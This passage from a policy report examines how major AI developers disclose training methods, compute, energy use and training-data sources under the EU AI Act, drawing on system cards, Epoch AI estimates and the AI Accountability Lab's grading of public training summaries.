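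Google describes its training methods in two parts of its card. The section on data mentions instruction tuning, human preferences and reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematical proofs. A list of safety measures adds "conditional pre-training" and feedback from a "critic", without explaining either term. OpenAI's section on data and training names only reinforcement learning, though the card mentions post-training elsewhere.

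The Form recommends 400 words for this. Even its generic sample answer gives the number of passes over the data, which is missing from the training sections of all four closed developers' cards.

#### How the developers did it

OpenAI's paragraph on reinforcement learning, at about 90 words, is longer than Anthropic's or xAI's accounts, but it is mostly about results. OpenAI says the models learn to "try different strategies" and to recognise their mistakes. It doesn't say what tasks the models practised on, what earned a reward or how long the training lasted. Anthropic reports a new safety training pipeline with "specification updates, revamped data pipelines, and retooled algorithms", but doesn't describe the changes. xAI says its mid-training was "targeted" at specific knowledge and capabilities, but doesn't name any.

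OpenAI is more forthcoming about training for safety. To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, it took conversations that resembled real ones, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. To make the model more honest, it set tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Another company could try these procedures from the descriptions. OpenAI evidently can explain a training step in two or three sentences, and it chose to do so where the explanation makes the product look safer and probably does little commercial harm.

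LLM Stats, a site that collects information on models, adds a little detail about the "model-based graders" mentioned in the Grok 4.1 card. It relays xAI's account that it used advanced reasoning models to judge responses automatically and at scale during reinforcement learning. The account leaves out what the graders looked for and how xAI checked their judgement.

Meta's card isn't much better than the others on this point. The text is easiest to read in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, which reposts it with a few additions. The fine-tuning section covers safety, refusals and tone, but doesn't explain how Meta taught the model to reason or write code. A comparison of system cards alone would have put Meta near the closed developers.

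The launch post is where Meta describes its method. For Maverick, it proceeded roughly as follows:

1. It asked existing Llama models to judge the fine-tuning data and removed more than half of the examples as too easy.
2. It did a light round of supervised fine-tuning on the harder examples that remained.
3. It ran reinforcement learning on difficult prompts, and alternated between training the model and using it to filter out prompts that had become easy.
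4. It finished with a light round of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to fix remaining problems with the quality of its responses.

Meta removed 95% of the fine-tuning data for the much larger Behemoth. It also describes how it trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth's outputs (distillation) and trained Llama 4's image-processing component alongside a Llama model with fixed parameters.

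Even so, Meta only partly meets point 2(b) for Llama 4. In its post, Meta reports a new technique, MetaP, for choosing settings such as the learning rate of each layer, but doesn't explain how it works. It also mentions a new distillation formula without giving it. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta didn't name the Llama models it used to judge the data or disclose Maverick's other teacher models. The OSAI Index found no research paper on Llama 4 and no training code, only code for running the model. Because of these gaps, another laboratory couldn't repeat the training, although it could copy the order of Meta's steps.

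The post is also an advertisement. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the published material, recommends treating the post's performance claims as marketing, separate from the benchmark results in the card. The same caution seems sensible for claims about the method, such as the "step change in performance" that Meta credits to its choice of harder prompts. A regulator could ask for the experiments behind such a claim, while readers of the post have only Meta's statement.

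#### Why they did it that way

Meta also gives reasons for several choices, which the closed developers rarely do. It chose a mixture of experts because this gives better quality than a dense model for the same amount of training computation. It alternated the two kinds of layer to make the model more efficient to run. It kept supervised fine-tuning light because it found that heavier fine-tuning could "over-constrain" the model, limiting exploration during reinforcement learning and making the model worse at reasoning, coding and mathematics.

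The last of these reasons is probably the most useful to a competitor, because it describes a failure and so lets other laboratories skip an experiment that may have taken Meta a lot of time and computation. Developers usually have to mention the alternative they rejected when they explain a choice, so these explanations tend to include failures. They are therefore more sensitive than the names of the stages, which appear in textbooks.

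The closed developers give mostly general reasons for their design choices. Google explains the general benefits of a mixture of experts, but not why it chose a particular number or size of expert. Anthropic says it aims to make the assistant helpful, honest and harmless. This partly covers the requirement in point 2(b) to state what the model optimises for, but in the training section Anthropic doesn't explain why it combined human and AI feedback or how much it relied on each. In its passage on training, xAI gives no reason beyond wanting to improve the model.

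OpenAI makes one real exception, again on safety. It used to train models either to help or to refuse, depending on whether its policy allowed the request. It says this worked badly when the user's intent was unclear, for instance with biology questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. So it switched to judging whether the answer itself was safe, an approach it calls "safe-completions", and wrote a separate paper about it. This is the sort of explanation point 2(b) requires, because it gives the choice, the alternative and the reason for preferring one to the other. OpenAI's section on data and training gives no comparable explanation of how it trained GPT-5 to reason.

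Commercial secrecy would explain this pattern fairly well. It would also explain why OpenAI is more open about safety, where it has less to lose from imitation and can gain trust. Another possible explanation is that few readers of a system card want to know why a developer chose light fine-tuning over heavy, and engineers have more important work than writing up the reasons. A developer that kept its reasons secret could give them to regulators in confidence, while one that never wrote them down would have to reconstruct them for the regulators' file.

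### The cards of 2026

The evidence for 2026 comes mainly from Google and Anthropic, and mostly from models other than their newest flagships, so it isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI, xAI or Meta has changed its practice. It shows no change in the disclosure of architecture or size.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the earlier model's card for the architecture, training data and data processing. Readers learn that Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on a mixture-of-experts model, but not whether Google changed the design or how many parameters the new model has.

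Anthropic still names model families without giving their sizes. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls it Anthropic's most capable "Sonnet-class" model and contrasts it with more capable "Opus- or Mythos-class" models. These classes rank the models by capability, which may or may not correspond to their number of parameters. The opening summary of the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces the model as "the latest large language model from Anthropic".

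Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* page describes Grok 4.7 to customers in two sentences, as a capable model for coding and knowledge work that works longer on difficult tasks and checks its own work. That would cover part of point 1(a), but it is a reseller's summary and doesn't show what xAI itself has published.

The easy items are, if anything, getting easier to find. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) has a summary table for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that gives its description, acceptable uses, release date and modalities, so a reader doesn't have to search the system card for them. Anthropic describes the model there as "a faster, lower-cost complement to Claude Opus 5.5". The lower price doesn't establish that Sonnet 5.5 is the smaller model, since it could equally reflect more efficient hardware or a thinner margin.

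## Training compute, training time and energy

Of the five models in the 2025 sample, Llama 4 is the only one with published training quantities. No public figure for operations, days or megawatt-hours has turned up for the other four. Points 2(d) and 2(e) of Section 1 cover quantities, so this report gives no credit to a developer that only names its hardware. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers' openness, applies the same rule to its question about training hardware.

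| Model | 2(d) Compute and training time | 2(e) Energy | Closest published information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | None | Trained on Microsoft's supercomputers (launch post) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | None | Nothing found |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | None | Trained on Google's TPU chips (card) |
| Grok 4.1 | None | None | Nothing found |
| Llama 4 | Partial (card) | Partial (card) | Chip hours, power per chip and emissions |

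The four "none" ratings are provisional, though GPT-5's has some indirect support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, has to reason from indirect evidence about GPT-5, and it would have used an official figure if it had one.

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5 mentions Microsoft's Azure supercomputers but doesn't give the amount of computation. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro names TPUs, chips that Google designs, and links their efficiency to the company's commitment to sustainability, but it gives readers no way to work out how many chips Google used, for how long, or how much electricity they consumed. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI uses the word "compute" to describe a setting in which the finished model does more work on each answer, not to describe training.

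### What Meta published about Llama 4

Meta gives these figures for the two released models:

| | Scout | Maverick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | About 40 trillion | About 22 trillion | |
| Hours on H100 chips | 5.0 million | 2.38 million | 7.38 million |
| Power per chip | 700 watts | 700 watts | |
| Location-based emissions (tons of CO2 equivalent) | 1,354 | 645 | 1,999 |
| Market-based emissions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

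Location-based emissions depend on the power grid that supplies the data centre. Market-based emissions also reflect the clean energy a company buys. Meta's market-based emissions are zero because it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. Annex XI covers energy, not emissions, so neither figure directly meets the requirement in point 2(e).

The card doesn't give total operations, energy use or calendar time, but a reader can calculate the first two. Multiplying 17 billion active parameters by the number of training tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, gives about 4.1 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. Multiplying the chip hours by 700 watts gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours for both models together.

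That energy figure is probably too low. Meta says it adjusted the power for the efficiency of its data centres, but 700 watts is the rated maximum of an H100 chip, with nothing added for servers or cooling. Adding the overheads that Epoch AI uses for Grok 4 would bring the total to about 9,400 megawatt-hours. The emissions figures don't help much in checking this, because for both models they come to 0.39 tons per megawatt-hour of the lower figure, so Meta may have multiplied the same chip hours by a fixed factor.

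Scout's 5.0 million hours are about 208,000 chip-days, which would answer the part of the Code's Form about hardware days. But calendar time is impossible to recover because Meta doesn't say how many chips ran at once. Training could have taken three weeks on 10,000 chips or ten weeks on 3,000. The hours also cover only pretraining, so the computation for fine-tuning is missing.

Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for compute, training time, hardware or energy, because Meta didn't report compute in operations, left out the calendar time and the number of chips, and gave power in watts instead of an amount of energy. The energy score is rather strict, since one multiplication would give the amount. Meta submitted its own report for the index (Stanford CRFM, 2025), so it could have supplied the missing totals, but it repeated the model card in its answers.

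### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the same two main methods as the European Commission's guidelines, one based on parameters and tokens and the other on chip hours. Epoch prefers the first when it has enough information, because the second depends on utilisation, which developers rarely report. Utilisation is typically between 30% and 50% for large training runs.

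Meta published enough about Llama 4 to compare both methods. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, Scout's chip hours would allow 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Assuming 30% to 50% utilisation, the estimate falls to between 5.3 × 10^24 and 8.9 × 10^24. The count from parameters and tokens was 4.1 × 10^24, which implies utilisation of only 23%. The implied figure for Maverick is 26%.

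Several things could explain this. A mixture of experts can be harder to run efficiently, because the chips spend more time exchanging data. The simple formula also leaves out some operations, and Meta may have included hours that the formula doesn't cover. For the larger Behemoth, Meta reports 390 trillion operations per second on each of 32,000 chips, compared with the roughly 230 trillion implied for Scout. An outsider who assumed Behemoth's rate for Scout would overestimate Scout's compute by about 70%.

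This disagreement arises even though the developer has published parameters, tokens and chip hours. Without those inputs, the estimator has to guess more factors, and the errors multiply. Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three confidence levels, each meant to contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Confidence | Error in either direction | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer reports the details, or the only assumption is a minor one such as utilisation |
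| Likely | Factor of 10 | Some important details are ambiguous, such as the numerical precision |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | The training time and hardware are themselves mostly guesses |

Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is classed as speculative because Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about its training. If a speculative estimate is 10^26 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. The Commission's margin for developers' own estimates is much smaller, at 30%.

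When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's scores. This works only if the developer trained its model about as efficiently as the others.

### Estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100 hours to train Grok 4, the predecessor of the model in the sample. That is about 33 times as many as Meta reports for Scout and Maverick together. Epoch based its estimate on what is known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up its training. Epoch says that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the estimate has significant uncertainty.

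Those hours correspond to 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 operations at the usual utilisation. The total often quoted for Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26, would require 57% utilisation or some use of faster, lower-precision arithmetic. The difference is unimportant given the uncertainty about the hours.

Epoch AI converts hours to energy by taking 700 watts per chip, multiplying by 2.03 for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and then taking three quarters of that figure because chips rarely draw their maximum power. This gives 310 gigawatt-hours. Epoch then estimates emissions of 154,000 tons from the carbon intensity of natural gas, which powered xAI's data centre. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* (2026) reports a Stanford estimate of 72,816 tons for the same model, less than half of Epoch's figure.

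Neither figure is easy to check without data from xAI. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues argue in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) that the lack of such data has allowed inaccurate or out-of-context estimates to become misinformation.

Readers can also estimate a model's training cost from its chip hours. Epoch puts Grok 4's training at $490 million, based on rental prices of about $2 per chip hour. At the same price, Llama 4's pretraining would cost about $15 million. A closed developer has a commercial reason to withhold its compute, because a competitor could use the figure and a public price list to estimate its training budget.

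Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but it gives no total for GPT-5. Epoch reasons that new post-training methods for "reasoning models" made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now achieve what used to take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

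OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because that would have required more experiments, more high-quality training data and more time, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. But GPT-5's development, including experiments, probably used more computation than GPT-4.5's.

The argument is plausible, but it relies on estimates of costs and guesses about OpenAI's priorities. It also shows that extrapolating from earlier GPT models can greatly overestimate training compute. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue their trend. An estimate from test scores could also be too high, since GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the figure, though this might disappoint customers who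 take more computation as a sign of a better model.

### Why 10^25 operations matters in law

Training compute is the only quantity in Annex XI that can trigger additional duties by itself. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. When this presumption applies, the developer must document the Section 2 items, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

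Applying the threshold to the largest models hardly requires a precise figure, because an estimate of around 10^26 could be several times too high and the model would still be over the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 (February 2025) as the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also gives around 10^26 for recent frontier training.

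The compute figure matters much more for smaller models, particularly if they learned from larger ones. By the simple formula, both Scout and Maverick are below the threshold of 10^25 operations. But Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters. Running Maverick's 22 trillion tokens through Behemoth once, to produce answers to imitate, would take about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold even without Maverick's own training.

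It isn't clear how much of this computation Meta used for Maverick, or whether the Commission would count it. The Commission does count the generation of private synthetic data, which is similar. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that generated its data. Two honest developers could answer differently and report very different totals for the same training process. A regulator therefore needs the developer's method as well as its total, and a total in a system card would be less useful without the method.

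### Energy is the weaker item

Annex XI requires developers to report the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used. Stanford CRFM's sample of a good answer, for instance, converts 5 × 10^25 operations into roughly 10^4 megawatt-hours at a fixed rate per chip. Such an estimate adds little for a regulator that already has the compute figure. It also can't serve as an independent check on that figure, because any error in the compute carries over to the energy.

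The *Model Documentation Form* allows a developer to enter "N/A" instead of a number when a supplier withholds critical data. OpenAI might be able to use this option because it trained GPT-5 on Microsoft's machines. Meta, which trained Llama 4 on its own clusters, and Google, which designs its own chips, would have more difficulty using it.

But the exception applies only if the developer can't estimate the energy. Epoch estimated Grok 4's energy use from outside the company, using general assumptions about power use. A developer should at least know its own chip hours, which are the most uncertain part of Epoch's calculation, so an "N/A" from any of these five companies would deserve a follow-up question.

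Published figures for the energy of a single query are not enough to calculate a model's training energy. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. The calculation would also require the size of that share and the number of queries over the model's lifetime. Grok 4's estimated training energy of 310 gigawatt-hours is equivalent to more than 500 billion such answers. A model can have a low energy figure per query even after a very large training run if enough people use it.

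### Models from 2026

No published total for training compute has been found for any closed model released in 2026, but this is only weak evidence that developers' practice hasn't changed. The GPT-5.5 system card (OpenAI, 2026) again uses "compute" for a setting that makes the trained model do more computation for each answer.

As of October 2026, no outside estimate of training compute has turned up for a specific closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total computing capacity of five large developers, including OpenAI, but each company divides that capacity between research, training and serving customers. According to Ostrovsky, final training runs account for less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. The company totals can therefore put an upper limit on the compute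 used in a training run, but they can't show how much went into any one model.

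## Training data

A developer can keep its training compute and energy use private, but EU law requires it to publish a summary of its training data. The information covered by point 2(c) of Section 1 may therefore appear in two public documents, the system card and the training-content summary. From these, readers can learn broadly where the data came from, but very little about how the developer selected or checked it.

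Point 2(c) covers data for training, testing and validation, and it has eight parts. These are the ratings for three models in the 2025 sample, from their system cards alone:

| Part of 2(c) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, such as text or video | None | None | Full |
| Provenance | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Partial | Partial | Partial |
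| Amount | None | None | None |
| Scope and main characteristics | None | Partial | Partial |
| Curation, such as cleaning and filtering | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Methods to detect bias | None | None | None |

The table has no ratings for Grok 4.1 or Llama 4. Llama 4 would rate higher than these three on amount of data, because Meta publishes its token counts.

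### What the cards contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe their data in a few sentences, with very similar formulas:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The web | "publicly available on the internet" | "publicly available information on the Internet" | "publicly-available web-documents" |
| Other companies | "information that we partner with third parties to access" | "non-public data from third parties" | "licensed data obtained via commercial licensing agreements" |
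| Users | Information that users "provide or generate" | Users "who have opted in" | "user data", subject to Google's terms and user controls |
| The developer's own data | Information from "human trainers and researchers" | "data we generated internally at Anthropic" | "AI-generated synthetic data", and data from business operations and staff |
| Filtering | "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" | "deduplication and classification" | "deduplication, honoring robots.txt, safety filtering" |

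OpenAI begins its passage with "Like OpenAI's other models", so it hardly claims to describe GPT-5 specifically. Few readers could match the other phrases to a model either if the company names were removed. None of the three developers names a dataset, website or licensing partner in these passages, so all three disclose provenance only partially.

Anthropic gives the most detail on how it collects web pages. Its crawler, a program that copies content from websites, follows robots.txt files, in which site operators state what automated visitors may access. Anthropic also says it doesn't access pages behind a password, sign-in or CAPTCHA. These limits could still leave billions of pages, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it decides which to use. OpenAI and Google don't explain their selection either.

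On scope, Anthropic dates its web data to July 2025, while Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025 and lists its post-training data. In its data section, OpenAI only calls the datasets "diverse".

The developers name their curation methods but don't give enough detail to repeat them. Deduplication removes extra copies of the same text, but the cards don't define how similar two texts must be to count as copies. Classification sorts documents automatically, for example by quality, but Anthropic doesn't list its categories. Nobody reports what share of the data the filters removed, though Meta's launch post for Llama 4 gives the share of fine-tuning examples that it discarded as too easy.

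Most of the measures against unsuitable sources screen the content rather than the source. OpenAI uses safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that screens text and images, to keep out harmful material such as sexual content involving minors. It also tries to reduce personal information. Google filters out pornographic, violent and illegal child abuse material "on a case-by-case basis". These filters could remove a bad page from an otherwise acceptable website, but they wouldn't necessarily detect that a whole collection of books was pirated. Anthropic says it conducts "diligence" on its training data, which might cover piracy, but it gives no details.

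The bias rating is the most debatable. Point 2(c) covers information about the data, so this report gives no credit for tests of the finished model. Anthropic tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 for political bias and runs the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test of social bias. A developer could argue that these tests indirectly reveal bias in the data, since a model learns many of its biases there. But later training can hide a bias that remains in the data, and the tests don't show which data source a bias came from.

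The three data sections also leave out validation data, which developers use to check progress during training. Testing data is easier to find because the cards name many of the benchmarks the developers used.

### The public summary and its template

The second public document follows a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. On its page for the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the Commission calls the template "a common minimal baseline". It has three parts:

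1. General information covers the developer, the model, the date it reached the EU market, the types and size of the data, the latest collection date and the languages.
2. The list of sources has separate fields for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
3. Data processing covers respect for copyright holders' opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

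The summary template is mainly for people who want to enforce their rights. EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. According to the European Commission, the summary should help rightsholders assess what kinds of content a developer used and how far it met the conditions for lawful mining. For that, an author needs to know which websites the developer crawled more than how it filtered the data for quality. This may be why the template has no field for bias detection, even though regulators can ask about it.

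Developers report the size of their data by ticking one of three bands for each type:

| Type | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

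The bands for text are too wide to distinguish most current models. The middle band's upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit, and the highest band has no upper limit. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that Gemini 3 Pro falls in the same band as SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. In a later comparison of 11 summaries, Maynard found six in the highest text band, five in the middle one and none in the lowest. Scout and Maverick would also share a band, although Meta used nearly twice as many tokens for Scout. Developers may also exclude datasets that keep changing from the estimate.

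The digital policy group Open Future had proposed exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for settling on "broad, approximate ranges". An exact token count would help competitors estimate a developer's training compute, but using only three bands conceals far more than is needed to prevent that. The AI Office could split the highest band at 30 and 100 trillion tokens, for example, and competitors would still have only a rough idea of the total.

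The field on crawled websites is much more demanding. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it requires developers to compile and publish a list of the websites that supplied the most data. The MLex news article *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the rule, which refers to the top 10 percent. Even so, a developer that followed Pinsent Masons' reading would reveal far more about where its data came from than any of the three cards does.

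### Two descriptions of Gemini 3 Pro

Google has published both a card for Gemini 3 Pro, dated November 2025, and a *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), dated July 2026. The summary covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, including later models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Subject | Card | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Types of data | Text, code, images, audio and video | Adds examples, such as diagrams and speech recordings |
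| Amount of text | Nothing | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | Nothing | "a breadth of languages", including the official EU languages |
| Public datasets | "readily downloadable" datasets | Adds sectors, such as law and research, but no dataset names |
| Private datasets | Commercially licensed data | Adds subjects of unlicensed private datasets, such as mathematics |
| Crawled data | "data obtained by crawlers" | Links to a list of Google's crawlers |
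| User data | Data from Google products and from use of the model | Gives chats with Gemini Apps as an example |
| Synthetic data | "AI-generated synthetic data" | Names the Gemini 3 family as a source |
| Copyright opt-outs | Follows robots.txt | Adds Google-Extended, a control for website publishers |

Google-Extended is probably the most useful addition for a rightsholder, because publishers can use it to keep content that Google crawls from their sites out of training for Gemini models. But a publisher who learned about it from the summary would have been far too late to keep content out of Gemini 3 Pro, because that model's knowledge cutoff was January 2025.

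The rest of the eight-page summary is not very informative. Google repeats in four separate fields, including those for large public datasets and crawled domain names, that the data comes from the educational, government, legal and research sectors. The European Commission has told rightsholders that they will receive "a list of all large publicly available datasets", but Google doesn't name any datasets. It does list its crawlers, but it also uses crawlers to build its search index, so a reader can't tell which of them collected training data.

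The card is more informative than the legally required summary on two points. It mentions theorem-proving and problem-solving data, which the summary describes only as "reinforcement learning data". Google also writes in the card that its process "involves" filtering harmful content case by case, but in the summary that it "may" do so, which leaves it less clear whether Google filtered the data for this model.

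Google's summary covers the whole Gemini 3 family, which can make it unclear which model an answer describes. Google says it used the Gemini 3 models on the market to generate synthetic data. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model in the family, so this answer seems to fit its successors better. Google may have used an early version of Gemini 3 Pro to generate data for the final one, but this isn't clear from the summary.

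### Other summaries from 2026

OpenAI has published summaries for several models released after GPT-5, but none for GPT-5 itself has turned up. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) date from 29 and 30 July, just before the European Commission's enforcement powers began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market.

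The Astra summary includes several kinds of detail that the GPT-5 card lacks. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a source of text and identifies its own crawler as GPTBot. It selects the highest size band for text, images, audio and video, and lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data. It also uses a US government list of markets notorious for piracy as a signal when excluding websites. This check on sources addresses point 2(c) more directly than the content filters in the cards do.

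Some of OpenAI's other answers are hard to interpret. The company dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, so someone else must have collected the oldest material. It also says that "some data" was collected no later than 6 August 2026, which, read literally, leaves open whether other data was collected later.

The template also offers "yes" or "no" on whether the developer has licensed data commercially from rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it, explaining that it has "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives as well as the right to display content in its products. OpenAI may consider this the accurate answer, or it may have avoided a plain "yes" for legal reasons. A "yes" would suggest that the company sometimes pays for training data, which could be awkward in a copyright dispute.

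Anthropic's newer model descriptions are similar to its older ones. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on "a proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and other sources. It now also mentions synthetic data from other models, as well as user feedback and bug reports. The filtering methods it names are still deduplication and classification.

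### The AI Accountability Lab's audit

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a peer-reviewed paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They divide a summary into eight sections and check it against 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether that name identifies a particular legal entity.

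Each question belongs to one of six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which reflects whether someone could act on the information. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* page, the researchers gave each question a weight from 1 to 25 after discussing how much a missing answer would matter. They add up the weighted points and divide by the maximum. A score of 60% earns a C+, 50% a C, 40% a D+ and 25% a D.

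The paper tests the method on the five summaries the researchers had found by 12 January 2026, none of which came from a major developer. The researchers made the same complaint in March in Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, naming OpenAI, Google and xAI. Open Future had already objected in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, in December 2025, that major developers weren't meeting even the template's reduced standard, and quoted the data passage from the Gemini 3 Pro card as an example.

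The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the Lab had found 39 summaries and evaluated 38. The Lab judged that about 20 more were missing. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The Lab's published scale has no C-, so the usefulness grades are approximate.

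The researchers found no summary that named the specific websites a developer had crawled. They mention Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summaries don't identify the domains it scraped, so they can't be used to check the claim. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the version they used. Common Crawl periodically releases new versions with different pages, so a website owner can't tell from the name alone whether a particular page was included.

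The word "summary" in the field's title would seem a weak defence for developers who answer with categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", which is part of what OpenAI wrote for Astra. A summary of the most relevant domain names should presumably contain some names, and a percentage threshold such as the top 10 percent would make little sense if categories were enough. Still, no court or published decision appears to have settled the point.

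The section scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 summary show why the overall grade needs careful reading:

| Part of the GPT-5.5 summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled data | 73% | 24% |
| User data | 74% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 93% | 71% |
| Data processing | 90% | 57% |
| Whole document | 68% | 48% |

OpenAI got nearly three quarters of the transparency points for crawled data without naming a website. A developer can earn many of these points by filling in each field consistently, even with general answers. The low usefulness score better indicates what a website owner would learn. About a third of the 242 questions have little to do with point 2(c), because they concern the document itself or general information such as contact details.

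The AI Accountability Lab acknowledges that its weights are subjective, and other researchers might arrive at different grades. The Lab also assumes that the answers are true unless the summary itself contains a discrepancy. Differences of one grade probably don't mean much. For instance, the Lab's evaluation page for Google's Gemma 4 gives 59.5% and a C for transparency, but the Lab's overview gives a C+. The finding about website names is more reliable because anyone can check it by reading the summaries.

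By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, and the lab had graded 64 of them. For transparency, 46 got a C or C+. The A grades all went to European developers much smaller than OpenAI or Google, including the Swiss team behind Apertus. No model from the five developers in the 2025 sample got more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness, the two grades Gemini 3 Pro received. Small teams can evidently fill in the template well, so lack of resources is a poor excuse for a large company, though small teams may have less to lose by disclosing.

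### When a summary counts as missing

The Lab describes its analysis as preliminary, and its count of missing summaries depends on how it reads the law. The main difficulty is deciding which models need their own summary. As of August, the researchers had found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. They accepted that OpenAI might not need a second one if it had built Sol from Luna without significant changes, but they planned to treat such cases as separate models in future. This may partly explain why their count had risen to 46 by December.

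At least one entry on the December list is doubtful. The researchers list Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as missing, but Google names that model in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. They may have overlooked this, or may not accept a shared summary for that model, since their August post criticises Google for covering different models in a single document.

The researchers also list the summary for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as missing. Anthropic released the model in September 2025, after the duty began, and has published separate summaries for many of its later models, so a shared summary probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers could still have missed a document, since they say the summaries are very difficult to find. They don't list summaries for GPT-5 or Grok 4.1 as either found or missing. Llama 4's summary isn't due until August 2027.

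Euractiv reported on the audit under the headline "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". According to the Lab, the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries. The European Commission has also started to use its power to request information. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked leading developers about copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. She didn't name the companies. The AI Office may therefore receive details about training data that the summaries leave out, but the public wouldn't necessarily see them.

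### What remains unpublished

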